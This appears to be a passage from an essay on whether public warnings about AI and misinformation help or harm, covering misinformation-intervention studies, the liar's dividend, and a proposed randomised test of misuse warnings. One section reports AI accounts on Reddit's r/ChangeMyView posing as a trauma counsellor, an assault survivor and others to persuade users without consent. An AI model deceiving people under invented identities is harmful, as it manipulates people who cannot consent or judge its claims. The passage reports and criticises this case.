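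*Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* (Hoes, Aitken and colleagues, 2024) studied 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, tips on spotting fake news and news coverage of misinformation mostly reduced belief in false claims, but in the United States and Poland they also reduced belief in true ones. The results in Hong Kong were not statistically significant. Trust in institutions barely changed in any of the three places, and when the team questioned the Americans again a week later, all the effects had gone. A single burst of publicity when a model is released is therefore unlikely to protect or harm the public for long.

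### Politicians who call true stories fake

Public worry about fakes could also help politicians deny real evidence, a benefit known as the "liar's dividend". *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this in five experiments with more than 15,000 Americans. Participants learned of a real scandal, and some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation.

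Falsely denying a written report raised support for the politician by 0.17 standard deviations when the politician stressed that nobody could tell what was true any more, and by 0.21 when the politician blamed opponents. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of people who read a report with no response from the politician said they would not support that person, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false denial. False denials failed against video in three of four tests. They did not generally reduce trust in the media, and in a related experiment a fact-check could cancel the gain in support.

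These results show that people benefit from falsely dismissing evidence as fake, but not that warnings about AI are the reason, because Schiff and colleagues did not vary how much participants had heard about fakes. They also found that alleging misinformation was at least as effective as a plain denial, so it is unclear how much the allegation adds.

Between February 2021 and November 2022, the share of participants who had never heard of deepfakes fell from 22 to 8 per cent, and blaming opponents began to work against video. Greater awareness may explain the change, but the later experiment also took place just after an election and recruited people from a different pool.

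### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on r/ChangeMyView, a debating forum on Reddit, without its users' knowledge. The accounts posted 1,783 comments over four months, according to The Decoder. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter.

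The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. Critics objected mainly that users had never consented. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reported that the university stood by its approval of the study but said the principal investigator had received a warning. Reddit banned the accounts and said it would make formal legal demands. The university then told 404 Media that the researchers had decided not to publish.

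The researchers gave up publication because of how they had done the study, not because they thought the results would help propagandists. They had defended the work as useful for resisting manipulation. The moderators opposed publication because they feared it would encourage similar experiments.

By then the main result was already public. An unpublished summary was circulating, and articles such as PC Gamer's *Outraged Redditors discover they have been subject to a secret chatbot experiment* reported that the AI posts were three to six times more persuasive than human ones. That was enough to encourage an operator. Without a reviewed paper, though, other researchers could not check how the team arrived at that figure and whether it was sound. Withholding the paper at that stage therefore probably hindered researchers more than operators.

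Withholding the findings may have done some good as a penalty, since researchers who can't publish have less reason to run such a study. According to Live Science, the university also promised stricter ethical review, including coordination with online communities before an experiment. It is unknown whether either step has discouraged imitators.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared misuse of models released with a warning to misuse of similar models released without one. Single cases, such as the 2013 study of Facebook likes, can't substitute for that comparison.

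Comparing misuse of models with and without warnings would mislead, because developers are more likely to attach warnings to dangerous models. Suppose 100 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and operators misuse 20 per cent of them and 1 per cent of the rest. Developers put warnings on 80 of the dangerous models and 90 of the others, and the warnings have no effect. Operators would still misuse about 10 per cent of the models with warnings, compared with about 1.5 per cent of those without.

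| | Models | Misused | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a warning | 170 | 16.9 | 9.9% |
| Without a warning | 830 | 12.1 | 1.5% |

Warnings would seem to multiply misuse nearly sevenfold. Detection adds another bias in the same direction, because investigators who have read a specific warning know what to look for and will find more misuse of the models that carry one.

A site that hosts models could avoid the first problem by randomly choosing which new models carry a detailed statement about misuse and which carry only a general caution. It could then count how many people upload copies with the safeguards removed. These uploads are only a step towards misuse, but the site can observe them.

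Developers and platforms could also test whether public warnings reduce misuse more than private reports alone. They would report every newly discovered method of misuse to the platforms and publicly announce a random half. If platforms removed the accounts involved just as quickly in both halves, but operators adopted the announced methods more often, the public warnings would be doing harm.
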